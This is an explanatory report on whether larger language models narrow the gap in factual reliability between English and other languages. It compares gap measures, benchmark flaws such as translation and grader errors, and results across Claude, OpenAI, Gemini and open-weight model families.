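# Will larger AI models close the reliability gap between languages?

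## What is a reliability gap between languages, and how is it measured?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer factual questions more reliably in English than in most other languages. The reliability gap is how much less a person can trust the answers in another language, such as Swahili, than in English. Models have grown much larger since 2020, and their scores have risen in many languages, but people disagree about whether growth also closes the gap.

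Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025), in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, argue that the gap could widen. Developers increasingly train models on text generated by other models, and such text is good and plentiful mainly in languages that models already handle well. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, found that the strongest models had almost no gap in school mathematics once they had repaired a faulty test. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*, found that larger models were more accurate but saw no reliable sign that the English advantage shrank with size. These results concern different tasks and models, so they can all be right, but some of the disagreement comes from how people measure the gap.

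A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text. A token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. In pretraining, developers run the network over a vast collection of web pages, books and other text, and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to improve its predictions. The parameters store the facts the model can recall without looking them up. How well it answers in a given language therefore depends heavily on how much of the pretraining text was in that language, although some knowledge carries over from other languages.

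High-resource languages have a lot of digital text to train on, and low-resource languages have little. Spanish is high-resource, Hindi is somewhere in the middle, and Swahili and Yoruba are low-resource. The number of speakers is a poor guide to how much text a language has. Hindi has several times as many speakers as German but much less text online. According to Peppin and colleagues, easily available data covers only about 1,500 of the roughly 7,000 languages in use today. The labels are also only a rough guide to performance. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) ranks Telugu, a language of southern India, below Yoruba in resources. Yet on its test, the Chinese model Qwen3-235B, in its reasoning mode, scored 77.9% in Telugu and 49.3% in Yoruba.

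### Accuracy, hallucination and abstention

Reliability has three parts. Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of its answers that state something false or unsupported. Abstention is declining to answer when the model does not know. Two models that each answer 40 of 100 Yoruba questions correctly have the same accuracy, but if one says it does not know the answer to 50 of the others and the second invents answers to all 60, the first is more reliable.

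Abstaining is a limited remedy because it prevents invention without adding any knowledge (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025). Their paper, *HalluLens*, defines "hallucination" more narrowly than most, as output that conflicts with the model's training data or with the text it is given. By this definition, a model that repeats an outdated fact from its training data is wrong but has not hallucinated. Multilingual tests usually count any false statement as a hallucination, because outsiders do not know what was in the training data and so can seldom make this distinction.

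The split between false answers and refusals matters because models may not refuse often. *FactNet* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,000 facts in which OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, gave false answers to 22.4% of questions in English, 35.7% in a middle tier of languages and 44.1% in the lowest tier. It refused fewer than 3% of questions, so nearly all of the lost accuracy came from false answers that looked confident. Newer models may behave differently, but checking this requires a test that records refusals.

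Many tests, such as multiple-choice exams, score a lucky guess the same as knowledge. According to *SWORD* (2026), such tests measure whether a model finds the most plausible option, which is a different skill from judging whether a statement is true. OpenAI released SimpleQA, a set of short English questions with open answers, in 2024 in response to this sort of problem. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean counterpart, keeps SimpleQA's scoring of abstention, when a model declines to answer.

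### Three ways to express a gap

Take E as the English score and L as the score in the other language, both in percent.

- The absolute gap is E − L, in percentage points.
- The relative score is L ÷ E, as a percentage. Anthropic publishes its per-language results in this form.
- The error ratio is (100 − L) ÷ (100 − E): how many times as often the model errs in the other language.

All three measures are calculated from the same two numbers, but one can show the gap shrinking from an older model A to a newer model B while another shows it growing.

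| | English score | Swahili score | Absolute gap | Relative score | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 20 points | 67% | 1.5 |
| Model B | 90 | 75 | 15 points | 83% | 2.5 |

Swahili and English have moved closer together by absolute gap and relative score, but further apart by error ratio. Swahili errors fell from 60 in a hundred to 25, a cut of 58%, while English errors fell from 40 to 10, a cut of 75%. Swahili speakers are much better off than before, but they used to get wrong answers 1.5 times as often as English speakers and now get them 2.5 times as often. Claims about "closing the gap" are therefore ambiguous unless they specify the measure.

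Health statisticians encountered this problem earlier. Moonesinghe and Beckles (2015), in *Measuring health disparities*, show that absolute and relative disparities between two groups can move in opposite directions when a disease becomes rarer, or more common, in both groups at once. *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* explains that relative inequality also depends on whether one counts the people who have the disease or the people who do not. Relative score and error ratio differ in the same way, since the first counts right answers and the second counts wrong ones.

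The best measure depends on the use. Someone who acts on a model's answers cares about errors, so the error ratio suits that use, but it becomes unstable as scores approach 100%. On the repaired mathematics test of Peter and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 99.6% in English and 98.4% in French. The absolute gap is 1.2 points and the error ratio is 4, but that ratio reflects only four French mistakes and one English mistake on 250 questions. Google's Gemma 3 27B made no English mistakes on that test, so its error ratio is undefined. The absolute gap has a different weakness. Once English scores are near 100%, any further progress in other languages must shrink it, and on an easy enough test it will reach zero regardless of performance on harder questions.

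### Translated and native tests

Most evidence on the gap comes from English benchmarks translated into other languages. Their advantage is that every language gets the same questions. The benchmark usually translated is MMLU, a 2020 collection of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to US law.

Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2025) extended MMLU to 42 languages, including English, in *Global MMLU*. They ran all of the roughly 14,000 questions through Google Translate and then improved the translations where they could. The final version uses professional translation for 14 languages, volunteers' work for 11, and machine translation alone for 16. They also had 200 annotators read 2,850 of the English originals, 50 from each subject, and mark every question whose answer required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. At least three people read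 each question, and a mark stood if at least half of them agreed (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024, a longer version of the paper).

Singh and colleagues marked 28% of the sample as culturally sensitive and the rest as culturally agnostic. Of the cultural marks, 86.5% were for Western culture, and of the regional marks, 64.5% were for North America. The sensitive share was 68% in the humanities and about 3% in science and mathematics. If a model does worse in Swahili on an agnostic chemistry question, language is the likely cause, but a worse result on US voting behaviour is weak evidence of how well the model handles what Swahili speakers need to know. Models' rankings also changed by an average of 7.3 places on the sensitive questions and 3.7 on the agnostic ones. Labelling does not remove the bias, since Singh and colleagues kept the original questions and added no local ones.

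MMLU-ProX is a harder test on the same principle. Xuan and colleagues built it from a successor to MMLU that has ten answer options and puts more emphasis on reasoning, with the same 11,829 questions in each of 29 languages. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 translated the questions, then criticised and revised its translations. Two OpenAI models checked for serious discrepancies, and professional translators rated a sample in 15 languages. Average accuracy ratings ranged from 4.06 out of 5 for Yoruba to 4.90 for Korean. Among the 36 models tested, the best score was 80.7% in English and 57.0% in Yoruba. That is an absolute gap of 23.7 points, a relative score of 71% and an error ratio of 2.2.

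The number of options affects these figures too. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses evenly among n options on the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/n. The absolute gap is then (1 − 1/n) times the true difference in knowledge, which is three-quarters of it with four options and nine-tenths with ten. So the same model can show a smaller absolute gap on Global-MMLU than on MMLU-ProX simply because Global-MMLU has fewer options, which makes guesses more likely to be right. The factor cancels in the error ratio. Real models guess better than chance, so the formula is only a first approximation.

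Like most multilingual tests, MMLU-ProX measures factual knowledge and reasoning together. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports a manual sorting of Qwen3-235B's errors in 11 languages, in which most errors came from faulty reasoning or missing facts and few from misreading the language. A rising score on such a test may reflect better mathematics, so it is only indirect evidence of factual reliability.

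Native benchmarks use questions that people wrote in the language itself, often for local exams. They can cover topics that a translated US exam cannot, such as local history or traffic law. INCLUDE-2.0 is the largest, with 91 languages. Scores on these benchmarks are hard to compare across languages, because a lower score in Yoruba than in Korean may mean that the model is worse at Yoruba or that the Yoruba exam was harder. Romanou and colleagues address this by pairing each question with an English translation, which lets them compare the same item in two languages but reintroduces translation errors.

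### What distorts a measured gap

Translation errors are the best-documented problem. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) examines tests that DeepL translated into 20 European languages. In one French item, an option meaning morally "wrong" became "faux", which means factually false. Across eight models, accuracy was 6 to 8 points lower on translations with at least one error, after controlling for whether the model could solve the English original. In one round of error-marking, GPT-5.2 flagged 63% of the translated observations, from which Thellmann and colleagues estimated an overall loss of about 4.3 points. The analysis is correlational, and GPT-5.2's markings matched those of professional translators only moderately well. Still, a few points is a large part of many reported gaps.

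They also found that the ranking of models barely changed when they statistically removed the errors, which suggests a roughly equal penalty for every model. That is reassuring for comparisons of the absolute gap between models. For the error ratio it is bad news. Say a model truly errs on 10% of questions in English and 15% in Danish, a ratio of 1.5, and bad translations add 4 points of Danish errors. The measured ratio is 1.9. Now a successor cuts the true errors to 2% and 3%. The true ratio is still 1.5, but the measured one is 3.5, and the gap appears to have widened dramatically because the translations stayed as bad as they were. (The penalty may not stay constant. Peter and colleagues noticed that most models coped with a translation that had turned Tuesday into Thursday.)

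Peter and colleagues examined MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems that human translators had put into ten languages. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. Much of that gap came from the scoring program misreading French number formats, where 2.000 means two thousand. Fixing this added 10 points, and correcting the questions added another 8.4. Gemma 3 27B's score in Bengali rose from 45.2% to 91.2%, mainly because its answers in Bengali numerals were no longer marked wrong. However, Peter and colleagues retranslated or reworded the questions that most strong models failed, and repeated this until the models could solve them. This could have removed some genuine language failures along with the bad translations.

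MGSM is also saturated. Almost every strong model now scores near 100%, so the test can't separate the top models or show a gap that harder questions might reveal. Saturated tests are often contaminated too, meaning that their questions have leaked into the training data. If the English version has leaked more than the others, the test will overstate the gap. Bang and colleagues report both problems in TruthfulQA, a well-known English test, along with wrong answers in its key. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt SimpleQA partly to remove such errors. Wrong answers in the key raise the measured error rate by about the same amount in every language, which pulls the error ratio towards 1 and hides part of a real gap.

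In open-answer tests, the grader is another source of error. Hundreds of thousands of free-form answers are too many to check by hand, so researchers usually have another language model grade them. *MSQA* (2026) lists a model as the grader for both SimpleQA and its Chinese counterpart. But these graders are weakest in the languages where the gap matters most. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveyed 33 papers that used them and found that eight never compared the grader with human judgement. One study it reviews measured how consistent graders were across 25 languages and found an average Fleiss' kappa of about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Another found that GPT-4 tended to give generous scores when humans disagreed, most of all in lower-resource languages. If a grader is more generous in Yoruba than in English, the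 gap will look smaller than it is.

### Scale and generation

Measuring a gap accurately does not show why it changed. Scale means a model's parameter count, its training data and the computation used to train it. Generation means which release it is. A newer model is often larger, but its developers have usually also changed the mix of languages in its data and the methods of its later training, so a gap that narrows from one release to the next may have nothing to do with size. Outsiders cannot separate the effects of scale and generation in commercial models, because the companies do not publish parameter counts. The cleaner comparison uses a size ladder, a set of models from one family and generation that differ mainly in size. This requires open-weight models, whose parameters are public.

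Scores on MMLU-ProX show that the gap between languages can change substantially without any growth in parameters. Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B are successive models from the Chinese company Alibaba, each with about 32 billion parameters. Between them, the English score rose from 68.7% to 71.8% and the Swahili score from 35.0% to 46.4%, which cut the absolute gap from 33.7 points to 25.4 and the error ratio from 2.1 to 1.9. The Yoruba score fell from 27.3% to 25.7%, so its gap with English grew. The two models may have been trained on different data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training method. A more controlled comparison is Qwen3-32B with and without its reasoning mode, in which the same model works through a problem at length before it answers. Switching the mode on raised the Swahili score from 46.4% to 56.7% but lowered the Yoruba score from 25.7% to 18.8%.

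## Have the gaps narrowed from one generation of models to the next?

The gaps on translated exam questions have narrowed a great deal since 2024, most of all in the languages that started furthest behind. The longest record comes from Anthropic, which tests its Claude models on MMLU in English and 14 other languages and publishes relative scores. In November 2026, its documentation page *Multilingual support* gave these scores for its newest models. An earlier edition of the page covers the models of 2025, and an older table goes back to Haiku 3.5, from 2024. Haiku is the cheapest and least capable tier of Claude, and above it come Sonnet, Opus and Fable.

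| Model | Test conditions | Spanish | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 3.5 | older test, no extended thinking | 94.6 | 80.1 | 72.9 | 64.7 | 46.1 |
| Haiku 4.5 | older test, extended thinking | 96.4 | 92.4 | 90.4 | 78.3 | 52.7 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Global-MMLU, maximum effort | 98.1 | 96.6 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 87.0 |
| Sonnet 3.5 v2 | older test, no extended thinking | 96.9 | 89.3 | 85.9 | 83.9 | 64.9 |
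| Sonnet 3.7 | older test, extended thinking | 97.6 | 94.2 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 76.7 |
| Sonnet 4 | older test, extended thinking | 97.5 | 95.8 | 94.4 | 87.1 | 76.4 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | older test, extended thinking | 98.2 | 96.7 | 95.4 | 91.1 | 79.7 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Global-MMLU, maximum effort | 99.0 | 98.5 | 97.2 | 96.9 | 93.6 |
| Opus 4 | older test, extended thinking | 98.0 | 96.7 | 95.2 | 89.5 | 78.9 |
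| Opus 4.1 | older test, extended thinking | 98.1 | 96.8 | 95.7 | 89.8 | 80.3 |
| Opus 5.5 | Global-MMLU, maximum effort | 99.3 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
| Fable 5.2 | Global-MMLU, maximum effort | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 98.5 |

The gap for Spanish was small to begin with. Most of the gap for Hindi and Bengali had closed by 2025, when even Haiku 4.5 scored above 90% in both. Yoruba was the last to catch up. Haiku gained only 6.6 points in Yoruba between versions 3.5 and 4.5, then 34.3 points by version 5.5.

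### Did the models improve, or did the test change?

Some of this progress may come from a change in test conditions rather than from better models. Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.5 v2 answered without extended thinking, Anthropic's reasoning mode, while every later model used it. Sonnet's Yoruba score rose by 11.8 points between the last version tested without it and the first tested with it.

More thinking can narrow the gap between languages even when the model stays the same. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the accuracy of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models at low, medium and high effort. As effort rose, the larger model went from 49.7% to 58.1% to 62.4% in Yoruba, and from 79.6% to 83.3% to 84.6% in French. Its Yoruba score therefore rose from 62% to 74% of its French score, about as much as Sonnet's did. Thinking could explain most of Sonnet's jump.

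On the same test with thinking on, scores improved slowly in 2025. From Sonnet 3.7 in February to Sonnet 4.5 in September, they rose 3.0 points in Yoruba and 1.9 in Swahili, and Sonnet 4 scored lower in Swahili than Sonnet 3.7.

The big gains first appear in the November 2026 table. For that table, Anthropic switched from MMMLU, OpenAI's set of professional translations into 14 languages, to Global-MMLU, and began running every model at maximum effort. No model appears in both the old and the new tables, so there is no direct way to subtract the effect of the switch. There are three reasons to think the switch explains only a small part of the gain.

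The extra effort probably matters least. Going from medium to high effort raised gpt-oss-120b's score by 4.3 points in Yoruba and 1.3 in French, whereas Sonnet's Yoruba score rose by 13.9 points from version 4.5 to 5.5. The new questions also don't look uniformly easier. Haiku 5.5 and Opus 4.1 have identical relative scores in Spanish and nearly identical ones in Hindi and Bengali, but Haiku 5.5 is 6.7 points ahead in Yoruba. A better Yoruba translation could produce that pattern, but Global-MMLU also uses professional translations for 14 languages, and these may well be the same translations.

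The best evidence is Claude Mythos Preview's score on the old test, MMMLU. *Section 6*, a set of online notes on the model's system card, reports that this model, from the tier above Opus, averaged 92.67% across the test's 14 languages in April 2026. Opus 4.1 averaged 95.5% of its English score on the same languages. For Mythos Preview's gap to be as large, its English score would have to be 97%, and the best English MMLU score in OpenAI's published results is 93.3%. If Mythos Preview scored 95% in English, its average shortfall was about 2.5% of its English score, against 4.5% for Opus 4.1. So the gap did narrow on an unchanged test, although an average over 14 languages can't show how much of the improvement was in Yoruba.

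### Higher tiers have smaller gaps

The November 2026 table also compares models from about the same date. In Yoruba, the shortfall from English is 1.5 points for Fable 5.2, 3.7 for Opus 5.5, 6.4 for Sonnet 5.5 and 13.0 for Haiku 5.5, so it roughly doubles with each step down. Swahili follows the same pattern, at 0.8, 1.7, 3.1 and 6.0 points. In Spanish the shortfall is also smallest for Fable 5.2, but even for Haiku 5.5 it is only 1.9 points. Using the cheapest model therefore puts Yoruba speakers at a much greater disadvantage than Spanish speakers.

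This may not be an effect of size. Anthropic does not publish parameter counts, so tiers are only a proxy for size, and they may also differ in their training data, their later training and how long they think at maximum effort. If Haiku 5.5 is smaller than Opus 4.1, as its tier suggests, then a little over a year of other improvements mattered more in Yoruba than the difference in size. OpenAI publishes the sizes of its two gpt-oss models, roughly 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. At high effort, the smaller one scored 30.1 points lower in Yoruba than in French and the larger one 22.2 points lower, which fits the pattern in Claude.

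### Other developers

OpenAI has published actual accuracies, so its results can be checked against all three measures of the gap. The gpt-oss model card gives MMMLU scores for three of the company's 2025 reasoning models, o3-mini, o4-mini and o3. OpenAI's *simple evals*, a public repository of test results, gives their English MMLU scores at the same effort setting. o3-mini and o4-mini are successive versions of a small model, and o3 is the more capable model that OpenAI released with o4-mini.

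| | English score | Swahili score | Yoruba score | Absolute gap, Yoruba | Relative score, Yoruba | Error ratio, Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 86.9 | 73.8 | 63.7 | 23.2 points | 73% | 2.8 |
| o4-mini | 90.3 | 81.3 | 70.8 | 19.5 points | 78% | 3.0 |
| o3 | 93.3 | 86.0 | 78.0 | 15.3 points | 84% | 3.3 |

The gap between Yoruba and English narrowed when measured by absolute gap or relative score, but widened when measured by error ratio. From o3-mini to o4-mini, errors fell by a fifth in Yoruba and by a quarter in English. The error ratio for Swahili hardly changed, at 2.0, 1.9 and 2.1. Relative scores alone, as in Anthropic's tables, would not have shown the widening in Yoruba.

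OpenAI's 2023 results do not fit with its later ones. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) takes GPT-4's scores from OpenAI's own report: 85.5% in English, 78.5% in Swahili and 77.5% in Welsh. That puts Swahili at 92% of English, a higher ratio than o3-mini's two years later. The most likely reason is the way OpenAI ran the test. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI translated the questions by machine, showed the model three worked examples before each one, and kept the word "Answer" and the option letters in English. Some translations also left proper nouns in English, which OpenAI thought might help the model.

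The public figures for Google's models are mostly averages across languages. The independent benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first, at 93.2%, on its *Global-MMLU-Lite Benchmark*, a shortened Global-MMLU in 16 languages. Its *Multilingual AI Model Benchmark* also ranked the model first in Swahili, Yoruba and Burmese. On Global PIQA, a test of common sense in more than 100 languages, Google's average rose from 91.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 93.4% for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 90.2% to 92.8% for the cheaper Flash models, according to a Google table reproduced in the blog post *Checking in on multilingual large language models*. Without a separate English figure, these averages can't show whether the gap changed.

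Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the long safety and capability documents that it issues with new models, have the same limitation because they report averages across languages. The September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives averages over Global-MMLU's 42 languages of 94.0% for Fable 5.1, 93.6% for Fable 5, 92.5% for Opus 5 and 89.0% for Sonnet 5. The four models scored almost the same on MILU, a test of culturally grounded knowledge in ten Indian languages and English, with results from 93.0% down to 89.3%. This is mildly reassuring, since it suggests that the high scores do not depend on translated American exams. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 also report an average for INCLUDE, which draws on regional exams in 44 languages.

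### From relative scores to errors

If r is the relative score and E is the English accuracy, both as fractions, then

error ratio = 1 + (1 − r) × E ÷ (1 − E).

The error ratio is 1 plus the shortfall in the relative score times the odds of a right answer in English, so the same shortfall gives a higher ratio as English improves. Anthropic's table doesn't include English accuracy. Fable 5.1's 42-language average of 94.0% suggests that its English accuracy is slightly higher, so 95% is a reasonable assumption for Fable 5.2. The odds are then 19 to 1, and a shortfall of 1.5% in Yoruba gives an error ratio of about 1.3. The ratio would be 1.2 if English accuracy were 93%, and 1.5 if it were 97%. If Opus 5.5 is also at 95% in English, its ratio is 1.7.

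The gap in the Opus tier has also narrowed by this measure. If Opus 4.1 scored 92% in English, its error rate in Yoruba was about 3.3 times its error rate in English. Opus 5.5 would have to score above 98% in English to have a ratio that high.

For Haiku, the answer depends on English scores that Anthropic has not published. If Haiku 3.5 scored 80% in English, its error rate in Yoruba was 3.2 times its error rate in English. For Haiku 5.5, the ratio is 2.5 if its English score is 92% and 3.5 if it is 95%. Haiku gives far fewer wrong answers in Yoruba than it did in 2024, but the ratio may not have fallen.

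### What a test near its ceiling can show

Much of the recent narrowing comes from English scores having almost no room left to rise. OpenAI's o3 scored 93.3% in English in 2025, and well over a year later the best models are probably only a point or two higher. The top five models in French on Artificial Analysis' *Benchmark multilingüe de modelos de IA* all scored 93 or 94. Artificial Analysis also ranked Gemini 3 Flash Preview with reasoning turned off above Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a stronger and more expensive model, so the test no longer measures much of the difference between them.

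Small differences between the top scores mean little. Anthropic ran each model on Global-MMLU once in its system-card tests, and with about 14,000 questions a score of 94% has a standard error of 0.2 points. The difference between Fable 5.2's 99.8% in Spanish and 99.5% in German could be due to chance. Its 1.5-point shortfall in Yoruba is too large to be chance, but it could change depending on which questions are counted. Anthropic leaves out questions that its safety classifiers blocked or that the model did not answer, up to 1.7% of the total for any score. If 1.7% were missing in Yoruba and none in English, and Fable 5.2 would have got all the missing questions wrong, the shortfall would be about 3 points.

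MMLU's answer key also contains mistakes, and they make up a larger share of the measured errors as models improve. If Fable 5.2 scores 95% in English and the key causes three errors per hundred questions in both languages, the model's true error rates are about 2% in English and 3.4% in Yoruba. The ratio of Yoruba to English errors is then 1.7 instead of 1.3.

Gaps can be wider on harder questions. The best Yoruba score on MMLU-ProX was 71% of the best English score, whereas on the easier MMLU, the Yoruba scores of strong 2025 models such as Opus 4.1 and o3 were 80% to 84% of their English scores.

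Lucky guesses on a four-option test also inflate the relative scores, mostly the lower ones. A simple correction, which assumes that guesses are spread evenly across the options, cuts Haiku 3.5's relative score in Yoruba from 46% to about 22% if its English score is 80%. The same correction cuts Haiku 5.5's from 87% to about 82% if its English score is 92%. The published figures therefore understate both Haiku's improvement in Yoruba and its remaining gap with English.

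The multiple-choice format is a more serious problem. In OpenAI's published English results, GPT-4.5 scored 90.8% on MMLU and o4-mini, at high effort, scored 90.3%, but on SimpleQA's open questions they scored 62.5% and 19.3%. Since two models half a point apart on MMLU can differ threefold in recall even within English, a relative score of 98.5% on MMLU is weak evidence that Yoruba speakers get equally dependable answers to open questions.

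### Languages missing from the series

Yoruba has the lowest scores in Anthropic's table, but models do much worse in some other languages. *IrokoBench* (2024) tested models in 16 African languages. GPT-4o scored 61.2% in Yoruba, slightly above its average of 60.0% across the 16. It scored 43.2% in Twi, 37.8% in Wolof and 33.6% in Ewe, which each have millions of speakers in West Africa.

From GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, the English score rose from 72.0% to 87.4% and the Yoruba score from 37.2% to 61.2%. Twi and Wolof gained only about 5 points each, and Ewe lost 1.2. All three fell further behind English in absolute gap, relative score and error ratio. Their scores are so low that they may reflect little more than guessing, so the models may have known almost nothing in these languages at either date. The results are from 2024, and newer models may well do better.

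Global-MMLU includes none of the three, but it does include Igbo and Chichewa, and its 42-language average somewhat limits how badly the best models can do in the languages that Anthropic doesn't list. If Fable 5.1 scores 95% in English, an average of 94.0% means that the other 41 languages fall short of English by a combined 42 points. Three of them could each be 14 points behind only if the rest all matched English. Sonnet 5 averages 89.0%, so its combined shortfall would be 252 points under the same assumption (less if its English score is lower), and it could be doing very badly in several languages.

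## Within one model family, does a larger model have a smaller gap?

In most open-weight families, the model with more parameters loses fewer points when an exam question is in another language instead of English. On tasks in which a model has to act, such as searching a calendar and sending emails, *OMNILINGUALGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) found that the absolute gap grew with model size.

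Claude's higher tiers also have smaller gaps, but open-weight families released in several sizes are cleaner evidence. Models in one such family usually share a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and much the same mix of training data.

*BenchMAX* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), an early comparison of model sizes across many tasks, found that scale did little to narrow the gap. It assembled ten tasks, including science questions, programming and choosing the right software tool, in 17 languages. Native speakers corrected nearly all of the machine translations. For each model and task, the paper calculated the average absolute gap between English and the other 16 languages, counting the gap as zero for any language that beat English. It then compared a smaller and a larger model from each of five families.

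| Family | Sizes compared | Share of tasks on which the larger model had the smaller gap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8B and 70B | 62.5% |
| Aya Expanse | 8B and 32B | 57.1% |
| InternLM2.5 | 7B and 20B | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5 | 32B and 72B | 50.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 9B and 27B | 28.6% |

B stands for billions of parameters. The percentages are consistent with seven or eight tasks per family, in which case the larger model won 19 of 37 comparisons, about what chance would give.

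But the count is a crude measure, because it treats a difference of a tenth of a point the same as a difference of ten points. Some of the smaller models were also too weak to show a gap. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 23.8% on the science questions across the 17 languages, about what guessing would give with four options. A model that guesses in every language has no gap, so any gap in the larger Llama model, which averaged 35.8%, would look like an increase.

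### Native exam questions in 91 languages

Romanou and colleagues built INCLUDE-2.0 from more than 220,000 four-option questions in 91 languages, 32 of them African. They worked with native speakers and regional associations to collect school and university exams, professional certificates and local licence tests from 86 countries. About 78% of the questions come from previously unpublished data. Each question comes with an English translation by GPT-5.5.

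GPT-5.5 also sorted the questions by how much the answer depends on place. Romanou and colleagues studied the effect of size only on region-agnostic questions, whose answers are the same everywhere, as in mathematics, physics or anatomy. A model that hasn't learned a local fact will get it wrong in any language, which would make the comparison less clear. On a sample of 100 questions, GPT-5.5's labels matched those of human annotators about 80% of the time.

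The table gives average accuracy on these questions, in percent. The last three columns follow from the two scores.

| Model | Original language | English | Absolute gap | Relative score | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.6 | 58.8 | 9.2 points | 84% | 1.22 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 60.3 | 66.5 | 6.2 points | 91% | 1.19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 65.2 | 69.2 | 4.0 points | 94% | 1.13 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 60.1 | 69.7 | 9.6 points | 86% | 1.32 |
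| Qwen 3 14B | 62.5 | 71.2 | 8.7 points | 88% | 1.30 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 64.3 | 71.6 | 7.3 points | 90% | 1.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.5 | 53.8 | 16.3 points | 70% | 1.35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.7 | 66.8 | 10.1 points | 85% | 1.30 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 39.8 | 56.3 | 16.5 points | 71% | 1.38 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 50.0 | 63.0 | 13.0 points | 79% | 1.35 |
| Apertus 8B | 39.7 | 48.9 | 9.2 points | 81% | 1.18 |
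| Apertus 70B | 41.4 | 50.6 | 9.2 points | 82% | 1.19 |

In four of the five families, the gap narrows at every step up in size by all three measures, though the error ratio changes least. From Llama 3.1 8B to 70B, the absolute gap shrinks by more than a third, but the error ratio only falls from 1.35 to 1.30, because errors fall almost as fast in English as in the other languages. Corrected for lucky guesses, Llama's relative score rises from 43% to 76%, a bigger improvement than the table shows.

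Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland, is the exception. Its 70B version has almost nine times as many parameters as its 8B version but scores only 1.7 points higher in both English and the original languages, so the gap did not narrow. Something other than size must be limiting Apertus's accuracy on this test.

The next generation brought a similar improvement with little increase in size. Gemma 4 31B has a gap of 1.2 points on these questions, compared with 4.0 for Gemma 3 27B.

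### Why the pooled test found no reliable narrowing

Despite these trends, Romanou and colleagues concluded that there is no reliable evidence that the gap narrows with size. They based this on a regression that pools all the open-weight families. For a model with P parameters, it estimates the probability p that an answer is right:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ log P + β₂ c + β₃ c log P + adjustments.

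The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. c is 1 when the question is in its original language and 0 when it is in English. Romanou and colleagues centred log P, so β₂ is the disadvantage of the original language for a model of average size. β₃ is how much that disadvantage shrinks as models grow. The adjustments account for differences in how accurate families are and how fast they gain accuracy, and for some languages and questions being harder than others.

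The estimate of β₂ is −0.371, so the odds of a right answer are about 31% lower in the original language. The estimate of β₃ is 0.079, and a positive value is consistent with a gap that narrows with size. But its credible interval, the range of values that are plausible under the analysis, runs from −0.214 to 0.447, which includes zero.

That interval is too wide to show that size has no effect on the gap. If the logarithm is natural, the central estimate implies that a tenfold increase in parameters removes about half of the average handicap. At the low end of the interval, the same increase would more than double the handicap. At the high end, it would make models considerably better in the original languages than in English.

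The regression's pooled estimate of 0.079 is close to the average family trend in the table, 0.07, although the two differ in how certain the effect appears. The trends for each family, calculated as the same quantity, are 0.11 for Llama 3.1, 0.10 for both Gemma 3 and Aya Expanse, 0.06 for Qwen 3 and 0.00 for Apertus.

Some of the uncertainty comes from the models in the regression. It covers 22 models, including some too weak for the main table. The smallest has 270 million parameters. A model that small may be close to guessing on both versions of a question, which would leave almost no gap. If the gap widens as models start to learn and then narrows as they improve, a single straight-line slope will average the two phases together.

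The formula also gives every family the same handicap at a given size, but the families in the table differ. The two 70B models, from Llama and Apertus, have gaps of 10.1 and 9.2 points, while the smaller Gemma 3 27B has a gap of 4.0. Comparisons between families therefore understate how much size helps within each family.

The interval is still oddly wide. INCLUDE-2.0 has about 49,000 questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology alone, and each question has two versions. That much data would normally give a precise estimate of a coefficient that all families share. Romanou and colleagues fitted the regression with an approximate method, which may partly explain the width. But a wide interval seems about right for predicting whether the next family will behave like these, since there are only six families and their results differ.

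### Errors in the English versions

The four commercial models that Romanou and colleagues tested on INCLUDE-2.0 reversed the usual gap, scoring 3.3 to 8.5 points higher in the original language than in English across all question types. Local knowledge explains part of this, as a fact about Ghana may be easier to recall in the language people use to write about it. But on region-agnostic questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash still scored 81.1% in the original language and 75.5% in English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also did better in the original language, by smaller margins, while GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better in English.

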